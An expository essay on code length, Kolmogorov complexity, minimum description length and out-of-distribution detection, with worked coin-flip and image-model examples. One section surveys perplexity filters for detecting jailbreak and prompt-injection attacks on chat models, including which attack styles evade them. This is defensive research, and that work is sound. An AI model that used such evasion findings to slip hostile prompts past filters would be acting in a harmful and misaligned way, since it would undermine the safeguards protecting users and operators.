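# Description length as a measure of how unlikely an input is under a learned model

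## Code length, probability and complexity

The description length of data is the number of bits needed to write it down so that someone else can recover it exactly. Information theory relates this number to probability. A good code for English gives common words short codewords and rare words long ones, and the best code for any source of data sets the length of each codeword according to the probability of the item it stands for. A statistical model that assigns probabilities to inputs therefore also determines how many bits each input should take.

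That link suggests that if a new input takes many bits to encode with a trained model, it must be unlikely under the distribution that the training data came from. Engineers would like to rely on this inference, because a network trained on one kind of input can behave unpredictably on another. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether each new input comes from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) or from a different one (out-of-distribution). Code length is an appealing score for this task because any model that assigns probabilities to inputs already provides it.

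Inferring that an input probably came from somewhere else because it takes many bits to encode involves two steps. The first is that many bits mean low probability under the model, which is true almost by definition if the code is built from the model. The second is that an input with low probability under the model probably came from somewhere else. This is a statistical claim that coding theory doesn't settle, and it can be wrong even when the model is perfect.

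### Prefix codes and the Kraft inequality

A binary code pairs each possible input with a string of 0s and 1s, its codeword. Codewords usually follow one another without separators, so the receiver must be able to tell where each one ends. Prefix codes guarantee this because no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives a three-letter example. With a = 0, b = 10 and c = 11, a stream of bits splits into letters in only one way. With a = 0, b = 10 and c = 01, the code is no longer a prefix code because 0 begins 01, and the stream 010 could mean either ab or ca. Some codes that aren't prefix codes still allow only one reading, but for every such code there is a prefix code with the same codeword lengths, so using only prefix codes never requires longer codewords.

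Short codewords are scarce. Imagine a random stream of 0s and 1s from a fair coin. The chance that the stream starts with a particular codeword of length L is 2^(-L). In a prefix code no stream can start with two different codewords, so these chances belong to events that exclude one another, and they cannot add up to more than 1:

Σ 2^(-L(x)) ≤ 1, summing over all inputs x.

This is the Kraft inequality, from Kraft's MIT master's thesis, *A device for quantizing, grouping, and coding amplitude-modulated pulses*. Conversely, for any whole-number lengths that satisfy it, there is a prefix code with those lengths. Designing a code thus amounts to dividing a total of at most 1 among the inputs. A one-bit codeword uses 1/2, and a ten-bit codeword uses about 1/1000.

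Probabilities also sum to 1, which is why they correspond to code lengths. Take a distribution P and set L(x) to -log2 P(x), rounded up to a whole number. Then 2^(-L(x)) is at most P(x), so the sum over all x is at most 1 and a prefix code with these lengths exists. An input of probability 1/8 gets 3 bits, and an input of probability one in a million gets 20. Conversely, any prefix code with lengths L(x) defines a distribution Q(x) = 2^(-L(x)), whose total is at most 1. Grünwald calls this correspondence the most important observation of his tutorial, but he cautions that using a code does not require believing that the data came from the matching distribution, or from any distribution at all.

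### Entropy and the best average length

Many sets of lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality, so something more has to single out -log2 P(x). Suppose the inputs really do come from P, and somebody encodes them with lengths -log2 Q(x) for a different distribution Q. Ignoring rounding, the average number of wasted bits is

Σ P(x) log2 (P(x) / Q(x)).

The waste is never negative. The logarithm curves downward, so the average of log2 (Q/P) cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of Q/P. That second average is at most the sum of the Q(x), which is at most 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The waste is zero only when Q equals P. No prefix code is shorter on average than P's own code, though another code may be much shorter on a single input.

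The average length of P's own code is the entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948:

H(P) = -Σ P(x) log2 P(x).

Because each codeword must be a whole number of bits long, the best achievable average length lies between the entropy and the entropy plus one bit, as the mathematical review *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) states. If the encoder treats a long sequence as a single message, the extra length, at most one bit, is spread over the whole sequence and becomes negligible per symbol.

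For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time and its flips are independent, a head takes -log2 0.9 = 0.152 bits to encode and a tail takes -log2 0.1 = 3.322 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per flip, so the entropy of 1,000 flips is 469 bits.

A flip can add only 0.152 bits to the code length, even though no codeword is shorter than one bit, because arithmetic coding encodes the whole sequence as a single number. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and assigns the lower 90% to heads and the upper 10% to tails. It keeps the part that matches the first flip, divides that part in the same proportions for the second flip, and so on. After 1,000 flips, the width of the remaining interval equals the probability of the sequence. Specifying a point inside an interval of width P(x) takes about -log2 P(x) bits, so the overhead is small.

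The same procedure works with a language model in place of the coin. The model gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, these probabilities set the proportions, and the decoder recovers the text by running the same model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model's cross-entropy loss on a label, which training usually minimizes, is the length of that label in a code built from the model's predictions, so improving the predictions also improves compression.

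The formula also gives the average length when a code is applied to the wrong source. If the code for the 90% coin is used on fair-coin flips, half the flips take 0.152 bits and half take 3.322, for an average of 1.737 bits per flip. Writing down each flip directly would take 1 bit, so the code makes the data longer. Detection by code length depends on the code lengthening foreign inputs in this way.

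### The shortest program

In Shannon's theory, the code length of a message depends on its probability among all possible messages, and not otherwise on its content. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give two strange results of this in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. If a source emits every n-bit message with equal probability, a message of n zeros needs n bits like all the others, although a person could describe it in about log2 n bits by giving its length. And if a source has only two possible messages, one bit is enough to identify either, even if each is a thick book.

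Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed an alternative in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. A run of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The first n binary digits of π also have low complexity, since they need only a fixed program plus about log2 n bits to specify n. Most strings have no such shortcut, because there are too few short programs to give each string its own. Fewer than one n-bit string in 2^k has a description more than k bits shorter than itself, so the chance that a sequence of fair coin flips will compress by more than 20 bits is below one in a million.

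The complexity of a string x depends on the programming language, but only by a bounded amount. Putting a Java compiler written in Lisp in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a Lisp program that prints x. The complexity of x in Lisp therefore exceeds its complexity in Java by at most the size of the compiler, whatever x is, and the same argument works in reverse. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but for short ones it can exceed the complexity, which is why Grünwald and Vitányi consider a statement that K of a particular string equals a particular number, on its own, "not very meaningful".

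A worse limitation is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first with complexity at least m. This second program would consist of a fixed part plus roughly 2 log2 m bits to specify m. For large m, its total length would be far below m, contradicting the fact that the string it prints has complexity at least m. We can still approximate K(x) from above by running more and more programs and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This estimate eventually reaches K(x), but there is in general no way to tell when it has.

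In practice people estimate K(x) with an ordinary compressor such as gzip. The compressed file and the decompression program together form a program for x, so their combined size is an upper bound on K(x). The bound can be very loose. For example, gzip cannot exploit the pattern in the binary digits of π, so it barely shortens a file of them, if at all.

One way to describe x is to give a program that computes P, followed by the codeword for x under P. Hence K(x) can exceed -log2 P(x) by no more than K(P), the length of the shortest program for P, plus a constant. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) uses this to show that, for inputs from a computable distribution P, the expected complexity is at least the entropy H(P) and at most H(P) + K(P), again up to a constant. For a simple source like the coin, expected complexity and entropy are nearly equal. *Shannon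 Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes the opposite extreme, a distribution that puts all its probability on one complex string of n bits. Its entropy is zero, but the complexity of its only output is more than n. A large neural network may also have a long description, so the theorem constrains its expected complexity much less tightly than a coin's.

### Minimum description length

So far P has been given. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, used description length to choose it. He observed that the number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the model one assumes for them, and proposed picking the model that makes this number smallest. This became the minimum description length (MDL) principle. According to Grünwald, Wallace and Boulton had published a closely related method in 1968, but Rissanen developed his largely independently.

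In its original form, description length is the total length of a two-part code, L(H) + L(D|H). L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D using H. If H assigns probabilities to data, L(D|H) is -log2 P(D|H).

Suppose someone records 1,000 flips of an unknown coin and must choose between "fair" and "biased, with this particular frequency of heads". Stating the frequency exactly would take infinitely many bits. Stating it to a sensible precision takes about half of log2 1,000, or 5 bits, which matches the general formula in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, (k/2) log2 N for k parameters and N observations. If 900 flips came up heads, the biased hypothesis needs about 469 + 5 = 474 bits against 1,000 for the fair one, so MDL selects the biased hypothesis. If 510 came up heads, the best-fitting bias saves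 only 0.3 bits on the data but takes 5 to state, so MDL selects the fair coin. Without L(H), MDL would select the more flexible hypothesis both times, and it would always prefer a polynomial wiggly enough to pass through every data point to a smooth curve.

The weakness is in L(H), because different codes for hypotheses give different totals. This problem is severe for neural networks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that a two-part code requires rounding the network's parameters to some precision, and the choice of precision changes the total.

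Rissanen's early papers used only two-part codes. In 1984 he took up another approach, prequential coding, which encodes data one item at a time. Each item gets a code based on predictions from the items before it:

total length = -Σ log2 q(item t | items 1 to t-1).

Donoway and colleagues present the method as an exchange between Alice, who has a set of training inputs and their labels, and Bob, who has only the inputs. They begin with identical copies of a network. Alice encodes the first label using the network's current prediction, Bob decodes it, and both update their copies in the same way before moving on to the next label. At the end Bob has all the labels and the trained network, without Alice having sent the network's parameters, which might have taken billions of bits.

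The same can be done with the coin. The probability of heads starts at 1/2 and becomes (h + 1)/(t + 2) after h heads in t flips. Any sequence with 900 heads and 100 tails then takes 474 bits, about 5 more than if the bias had been known from the start. Yang and colleagues use the standard name, regret, for this excess over the best fit in hindsight. A universal code is one whose regret stays small across a whole family of models.

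Out-of-distribution detection usually starts after this process, when the model is trained and fixed. The model's own description length is then constant, so the detector only has to compute -log2 P(x) for the new input.

### What "many bits" can mean

A remark that some input "takes many bits" can refer to any of three quantities.

The code length -log2 P(x) measures how unlikely an input x is under the trained model. It depends on both the input and the model, so changing the training data will generally change it.

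Kolmogorov complexity K(x) depends only on the input, up to a constant set by the choice of programming language, and not on any model or training set. A high K(x) means that the input has little regularity of any kind, which is different from being unusual for a given source.

Finally, x has a length under other codes, such as gzip, an image format, a second model or a universal code. Every prefix code defines a distribution, so a long codeword means that x has low probability under that code's distribution, which may differ from the learned model's. The code must also be chosen before the input is known. Grünwald notes that once a sequence is known, anyone can design a code that describes it with the single digit 1, and this short description gives no information about the sequence.

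Four strings show how far these quantities can diverge. Each records 1,000 flips, and the model is the 90% coin, with entropy 469 bits. String A is all heads. String B is a random-looking mixture of 500 heads and 500 tails. String C is 100 tails followed by 900 heads. String D also has 100 tails, scattered at random among the heads. Their code lengths under the model are:

- A: 1,000 × 0.152 = 152 bits
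- B: 500 × 0.152 + 500 × 3.322 = 1,737 bits
- C: 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322 = 469 bits
- D: 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322 = 469 bits

Replacing a head with a tail adds 3.17 bits wherever it happens, so only the number of tails matters, and C and D have the same code length. The table also gives the length of each string under a plain code that uses one bit per flip, and a rough figure for the shortest description of the string by itself, leaving out the language-dependent constant.

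| String | Code length under the model | Shortest description of the string alone, roughly | One bit per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all heads | 152 | 10 | 1,000 |
| B: half and half, random-looking | 1,737 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C: 100 tails, then 900 heads | 469 | 20 | 1,000 |
| D: 100 tails, scattered | 469 | 470 | 1,000 |

The number 1,000, which takes 10 bits, is enough to describe A, and two such numbers are enough for C. Describing D means specifying which of the roughly 2^464 arrangements of 100 tails among 1,000 flips occurred, which takes about 464 bits, plus a few more for the number of tails. The figures for B and D assume that the strings contain no hidden pattern. Nobody can verify this for a particular string, but it is true of nearly all strings with the same numbers of heads and tails.

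The model in this example uses the coin's true probabilities, so these results are not caused by bad training. A is the most probable sequence, with probability 2^(-152), but its code is 317 bits shorter than average. That puts it well outside the typical set, the sequences with code lengths near the entropy that together hold almost all the probability. C and D are equally probable but differ enormously in randomness deficiency, the gap between the code length under the model and the shortest description available given the model. Researchers who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about which of the four strings to call unlikely, because these measures rank the strings differently.

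### Scoring a detector

A detector based on code length flags inputs whose codes are longer than a threshold number of bits. Lowering the threshold catches more out-of-distribution inputs but also raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers commonly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector catches against the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags by mistake, across all thresholds.

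The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, counting ties as half. Suppose the score is code length, and three in-distribution inputs have codes of 450, 470 and 490 bits while two out-of-distribution inputs have codes of 480 and 900 bits. The 480-bit code is longer than two of the three in-distribution codes and the 900-bit code is longer than all three, so the out-of-distribution input scores higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the out-of-distribution inputs tend to have the shorter codes.

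An AUROC measures how well a detector separates two particular data sets. The same detector can score close to 1 against one kind of foreign input and below 0.5 against another, so a high AUROC is evidence about the inputs tested but only weak evidence about any others.

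## First view: a long code marks an unlikely input

The simplest view is that the more bits an input needs under the trained model, the less likely it is, so a detector should flag inputs with long codes.

For discrete data such as text or coin flips, an input's ideal code length in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability under the model. Each extra bit halves the probability, so an input whose code is 30 bits longer than another's is about a billion times less probable. Sorting inputs from shortest to longest code therefore sorts them from most to least probable under the model, even if the model is bad, though a bad model's probabilities may be far from those of the source.

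### Levin's coding theorem

A similar relation exists without any trained model. Suppose a universal computer reads fair coin flips as its program. Now and then the flips happen to spell out a program that prints a string x and halts. The chance of this is the universal prior of x:

m(x) = Σ 2^(-length of p), summing over all programs p that output x.

The programs form a prefix code, so by the Kraft inequality the values of m(x) add up to at most 1. Leonid Levin's coding theorem of 1974 links this prior to Kolmogorov complexity:

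-log2 m(x) = K(x), up to a constant that doesn't depend on x.

The proof has two parts. First, the shortest program for x contributes 2^(-K(x)) to the sum, so m(x) is at least that large. Second, *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (Vitányi, 2012) constructs a prefix code with a codeword of about -log2 m(x) bits for each x, and a fixed machine that decodes it. A codeword together with the decoder is a program for x, so K(x) exceeds -log2 m(x) by at most a constant. The longer programs that print x therefore raise its probability by at most a constant factor in total.

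*Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) illustrates the prior m with a string of one hundred 1s. Fair coin flips produce it with probability 2^(-100), like any other string of that length, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a simple mechanical cause. Laplace noticed this around 1800 but had no way to quantify it. The prior m gives simple strings higher probabilities than complex ones. Ignoring the constant, the rough description lengths of the four coin strings give probabilities of about 2^(-10) for A, 2^(-20) for C, 2^(-470) for D and 2^(-1000) for B.

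The prior m is universal in the sense that, for every computable distribution P, m(x) is at least 2^(-K(P)) P(x), up to a constant factor. So if an input has a short code under a simple model, it cannot be very improbable under m.

This gives the first view a general form, in which complex inputs are improbable even for an observer who knows nothing about the source. But a detector has to judge inputs against a particular source, and the conditional version of the theorem, which Vitányi proves, comes closer to that. The computer receives an extra string y, which could be the whole training set, and the theorem equates -log2 m(x|y) with K(x|y), again up to a constant. (The ordinary definition of conditional probability, joint over marginal, doesn't work here, so m(x|y) needs its own definition.) No program can compute these quantities, so a trained model has to stand in for them. And a thousand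 heads have a short program whatever the training set is, so string A would be probable even under this ideal test.

### Bishop's density test

The idea entered neural network engineering through concern about reliability. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, observed that industry was slow to adopt neural networks because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of errors, proposed a way to measure novelty, and demonstrated it on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, describe the test as fitting a density model to the training inputs, then making no prediction for any new input whose density is too low. The reasoning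 is that the network probably saw too few examples in that region to learn what to do there.

Measurements such as pressures or flow rates vary continuously, so any exact value has probability zero. The model therefore gives a density, which is probability per unit of volume, and -log2 of the density replaces the code length. The two differ by a constant that depends on how precisely the measurements are recorded.

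Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, modelled the normal states of a system with a mixture of Gaussian distributions and used a novelty threshold to find epileptic seizures in a medical recording. Scott and Blanchard later wrote, in *Novelty detection*, that the standard approach is to declare an input novel where the density of normal data is low.

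A good argument supports the test if novel inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere in the input space. Their density is then constant, so the ratio of the normal density to the novel density depends only on the normal density. Inputs with a low normal density are therefore the ones that favour the novel source, and no other rule catches more novel inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The argument fails if novel inputs gather in particular places.

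In a lecture from *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) fits a two-dimensional Gaussian to 100 points and scores new points by -log P(x), using natural logarithms. The centre of the distribution scores 2.2 and a distant point, (3, -2), scores 9.6, so the density at the distant point is about 1,600 times lower. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the chance of drawing a point with a density that low or lower is also about 1 in 1,600, so here the density is a fair guide to how surprising a point is.

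That agreement disappears in higher dimensions. For a Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a small colour image, the density at an ordinary draw is roughly 2^2,200 times lower than at the centre. Such a draw is still typical, because nearly all draws have a density about that low.

### Turning a code length into a decision

Any particular long input is improbable. String D, an ordinary output of the 90% coin, has probability 2^(-469), and a page of plain English has a tiny probability under any language model. A code length is therefore evidence that an input is unusual only when compared with the code lengths of normal inputs.

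The usual way is to hold some normal inputs back from training and encode them with the finished model. Suppose there are n of these, and r of them have codes at least as long as the new input's. The detector then reports

tail probability = (r + 1) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 held-out inputs have codes at least as long as the new input's, the result is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the new input comes from the same source as the held-out inputs, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a result of 0.01 or less is at most 1%. An inaccurate model may miss inputs from other sources, but it won't raise the false alarm rate above the engineer's limit as long as normal inputs keep coming from the same source.

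The comparison inputs must be held out from training because a model encodes its training data in fewer bits than new data of the same kind. Nalisnick and colleagues trained an image model that used 3.386 bits per dimension on its training images and 3.464 on new ones, a difference of about 240 bits per image of 3,072 dimensions. A threshold set on the training images would therefore flag more normal images than intended.

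For the coin, no held-out sample is necessary, since the true distribution of lengths is known. The number of tails in 1,000 flips has a standard deviation of 9.5, which at 3.17 bits per tail gives code lengths a standard deviation of 30 bits around their average of 469. About 1% of sequences take 540 bits or more. A detector with that threshold gives these verdicts:

| String | Code length | Tail probability | Verdict |
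|---|---|---|---|
| A: all heads | 152 | 1 | pass |
| B: half and half, random-looking | 1,737 | below 2^(-700) | flag |
| C: 100 tails, then 900 heads | 469 | about 0.52 | pass |
| D: 100 tails, scattered | 469 | about 0.52 | pass |

B's code length is 42 standard deviations above the mean, and flagging it is plainly right. A passes with the best possible score because no sequence has a shorter code, and C passes because its code is no longer than D's. Someone who holds the first view accepts that both A and C pass.

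### Perplexity filters for text

Language models are the most direct test of this view because they assign an explicit probability to each token (a word or word fragment). Researchers usually report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token, so a perplexity of 1,000 is about 10 bits per token. Averaging keeps a long prompt from looking suspicious merely because it is long.

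*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2, a small language model, to score prompts meant to make chatbots ignore their safety training. The dataset contained 1,407 machine-generated attack prompts ending in long runs of unreadable text, 79 jailbreak prompts written by people, and about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections. Nearly 90% of the machine-generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200 after excluding some dummy prompts from the start of the generating process.

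The difficulty was that some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks, particularly short phrases and prompts containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Single-word messages such as "yes" and "continue" had no defined perplexity, because there was no earlier token to predict them from. A perplexity threshold of 1,000 was close to the best available and reached an F2 score of 87.2%. (F2 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to the first.) A classifier that used both perplexity and prompt length reached 94.2%, because the attacks were long and most of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexities were short. On test data, this classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but none of the 23 written by people.

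The improvement relies on more than the first view. Alon and Kamfonas trained the classifier on examples of attacks, so it learned what these particular attacks look like as well as which prompts are improbable.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two filters on five open chat models, with each model scoring its own prompts. One filter computes the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other splits the prompt into windows of 10 tokens and flags the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeds the threshold. Windows help when only part of a prompt is strange. If 180 tokens take 4 bits each and a strange stretch of 20 tokens takes 12 bits each, the whole prompt averages only 4.8 bits per token, but a window inside the strange stretch averages 12.

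At most 1% of the machine-generated attacks passed the whole-prompt filter on any model, and none passed the windowed one. Attacks adjusted to keep perplexity low mostly lost their effect on the chatbot, and the windowed filter still caught about 80% of them. But the whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of normal instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, with rates as high as 16% for one model. Jain and colleagues judged that rejecting about one user in ten would be untenable, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

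The false alarms come partly from how they chose the threshold. They set it at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests with no attack text attached, which ensured that none of those requests would be flagged but didn't limit false alarms on everyday prompts. Using held-out everyday prompts instead would have let them fix the false-alarm rate in advance, though the filter might have caught fewer attacks. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable, so each model also needs its own calibration.

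Even with a good threshold, perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, which can have little to do with meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The typo alone would push the sentence over Alon and Kamfonas's threshold of 1,000.

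Context can remove some of these false alarms. For example, "yes" is much easier to predict after a question than on its own. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) uses context to look for attacks in computer security logs. A language model trained on normal logs scores each entry given the entries before it. The method flags entries whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, on the assumption that attacks change the vocabulary, the syntax or the order of events. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* looks for individual tokens in a prompt that are hard for the model to predict.

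More recent tests confirm that perplexity detects unreadable attacks better than fluent ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) deals with hostile instructions hidden in material that Google's Gemini models read. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against attack text that people cannot read, but poorly against attacks in ordinary language. The filter may also need little extra computation, because the model computes the necessary probabilities anyway. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of fluent prompts at five thresholds. It flagged none of them at any threshold, although 346 of the prompts were successful jailbreaks. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), perplexity had AUROCs of 0.548, 0.760 and 0.197 for distinguishing hostile passages from clean ones in three collections of text.

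A defender of the first view can answer most of these objections. Fluent jailbreaks are probable text, so their low perplexity is correct, and *Breaking the Assumptions* attributes the filter's failure to its use against the wrong class of attack. The AUROC of 0.197 is harder to explain. It comes from financial texts, where the clean passages had an average perplexity of 20.1 and the hostile ones 11.4. The first view predicts longer codes for the hostile passages, which came from a different source, but their codes were shorter.

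### Photographs and house numbers

The best-known reversal of this kind comes from images. Nalisnick and colleagues set out to check whether modern generative models could serve as Bishop's density test. Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow, which is a network that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size by steps that it can undo exactly. Training pushes the vectors toward a simple Gaussian distribution, and the density of the image follows from

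log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The second term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around x. They trained the network with a little noise added to the pixels, which brings the density closer to a probability for whole pixel values. They reported the results in bits per dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it images from SVHN, a collection of street photographs of house numbers. They trained another Glow model on FashionMNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and then gave it the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each model also encoded images of a single shade and images of random pixels.

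| Images encoded | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Held-out images of the same kind | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Foreign images (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| A single shade | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

Under a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, a held-out photograph takes about 10,600 bits to encode on average, and an image of a house number takes about 7,300. The model therefore assigns a typical house-number image about 2^3,300 times the probability of a typical photograph. A detector that flags long codes would flag the photographs more often than the house numbers.

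Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The histograms show nearly the whole set of house numbers shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few odd images cannot account for the averages. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have avoided it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left it almost unchanged. Their model was not especially weak either, since it reached 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 3.35 for the larger original Glow. Two quite different kinds of model also gave house numbers the higher likelihood: PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and a variational autoencoder, which generates images from a small set of hidden variables.

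The effect also appeared with other training sets. Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to faces. When trained on the much more varied ImageNet photographs, it gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the opposite direction, the test worked as Bishop would have hoped. A model trained on SVHN gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs, and one trained on MNIST digits gave lower likelihoods to clothing. Testing only in this direction would have suggested that the method works.

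Researchers have since offered rival explanations for why image models behave this way, but the coin example shows that it can happen even when the model isn't faulty. If the 90% coin is replaced by one that lands heads 99% of the time, the old code is no longer the best one, yet it averages only 0.99 × 0.152 + 0.01 × 3.322 = 0.184 bits per flip. That is 184 bits per 1,000 flips, against 469 for the coin the code was built for. In general, the average length is the entropy of the new source plus the bits wasted by using the wrong code. Detection by long codes works on average only if that sum exceeds the entropy of the source the code was built for. A fair coin meets this condition, with 1 bit of entropy and 0.737 wasted bits per flip. The 99% coin does not, because its entropy is so low that the sum stays below 0.469 bits even with the wasted bits included.

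### What a defender can still say

A defender of the first view can drop the claim that short codes indicate normal inputs and still hold that long codes indicate unlikely ones. The random images in Nalisnick's experiment took 15.8 bits per dimension, almost twice the 8 bits needed to store each value directly, so any sensible threshold would flag them. Unreadable attack text also gets a long code. For such inputs, the comparison with held-out data still gives a tail probability with a known false-alarm rate, and the house-number result does not weaken it. This narrower view suits a monitor for failing sensors, corrupted files or gibberish, where the foreign inputs are likely to be more disorderly than the normal ones.

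Another possible defence is that the problem comes from modelling pixels directly. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected that their models had captured low-level statistics instead of the content of the images, and Dietterich recommends estimating density in a learned representation where images of similar things lie close together. That may well help with photographs and house numbers, but it cannot help in every case, because the 99% coin is a counterexample even when the model is perfect. A defender may also correct for an image's simplicity by subtracting the length that a general-purpose compressor gives it, but the score is then a difference between two code lengths and no longer the code length under the model.

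## Second view: a code can be too short as well as too long

The second view compares an input's code length with the average code length of samples from the model. A code much shorter or much longer than that average suggests that the input came from a different source, so a detector needs both a lower and an upper threshold.

### The typical set

The argument rests on the asymptotic equipartition property, which is the law of large numbers applied to code lengths. Over many independent flips of the 90% coin, the average number of bits per flip settles at the entropy:

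-(1/n) log2 P(x1, ..., xn) → H as n grows.

The total length grows in proportion to the number of flips, n, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √n. For 1,000 flips, the standard deviation is 30 bits, or 6.4% of the mean. For 100,000 flips, it is 301 bits, or 0.64% of the mean.

Formally, the typical set consists of the sequences that satisfy, for some small margin ε,

H - ε ≤ -(1/n) log2 P(x1, ..., xn) ≤ H + ε.

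However small ε is, the set holds nearly all the probability once n is large enough. Each member has a probability of roughly 2^(-nH), so the set has roughly 2^(nH) members. For 1,000 flips of the coin, that is only about 2^469 of the 2^1000 possible sequences.

String A, the most probable sequence, is not among them. It is 2^317 times as probable as any single string with 100 tails, but there are about 2^464 such strings, and together they account for about 4% of all draws.

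The smallest set that holds 99% of the probability would still start with A, because it is built by adding strings from most to least probable. The first view's detector accepts exactly that set. The second view's detector flags A because the coin almost never produces such a string, so flagging it adds almost no false alarms, and some other source, such as a jammed sensor, might produce it all the time.

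### Two thresholds for the coin

An engineer who tolerates false alarms on 1% of normal strings can split that 1% between unusually short and unusually long codes. The detector then flags any string whose code is shorter than about 392 bits or longer than about 547.

| String | Code length | Standard deviations from the mean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all heads | 152 | -10.5 | flag |
| B: half and half, random-looking | 1,737 | +42.2 | flag |
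| C: 100 tails, then 900 heads | 469 | 0 | pass |
| D: 100 tails, scattered | 469 | 0 | pass |

The lower threshold also detects the 99% coin, which went undetected under the first view. The coin's strings average 184 bits, 9.5 standard deviations below the expected length. Adding the lower threshold raises the upper one from 540 bits to 547, so the detector is slightly less sensitive to disorderly inputs.

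Under the first view, the detector misses a foreign source whenever the source's entropy plus the wasted bits is less than the normal source's entropy. With two thresholds, it misses the foreign source only when that sum is close to the normal source's entropy. For example, it misses a source that always emits string C, because that source has zero entropy and its 469 wasted bits exactly equal the normal source's entropy.

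### The Gaussian shell

Continuous data behave similarly. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the code length of a point at distance r from the centre is a constant plus r²/(2 ln 2) bits, so the centre has the shortest code. But the amount of space at distance r grows as r^(d-1), while the density falls as e^(-r²/2). The probability density of the distance r is proportional to their product, which peaks at r = √(d-1). In high dimensions, nearly all samples lie in a thin shell of radius about √d.

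With 3,072 dimensions, the radius averages 55.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The centre's code is about 2,200 bits shorter than an ordinary sample's, which is 39 standard deviations of code length, so almost no samples fall near the centre.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density, yet no sample looks like it. They conjecture that something similar explains why an image model trained on CIFAR-10 gives shorter codes to the house numbers in SVHN than to photographs like those it was trained on, even though it never generated anything resembling a house number.

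### Nalisnick's typicality test

Nobody can draw the boundary of the typical set for a large neural network, but checking whether a batch of inputs belongs to it requires only their code lengths. For a batch of M inputs, Nalisnick and colleagues compute

|average code length of the M inputs - entropy of the model|

and flag the whole batch if the result exceeds a threshold. The entropy has no closed formula, so they estimate it by the average code length of the training images. Averaging over samples generated by the model seems more natural, but it worked worse. To set the threshold, they draw 50 artificial batches of size M, with replacement, from 5,000 held-out images, and take the 99th percentile of the resulting differences.

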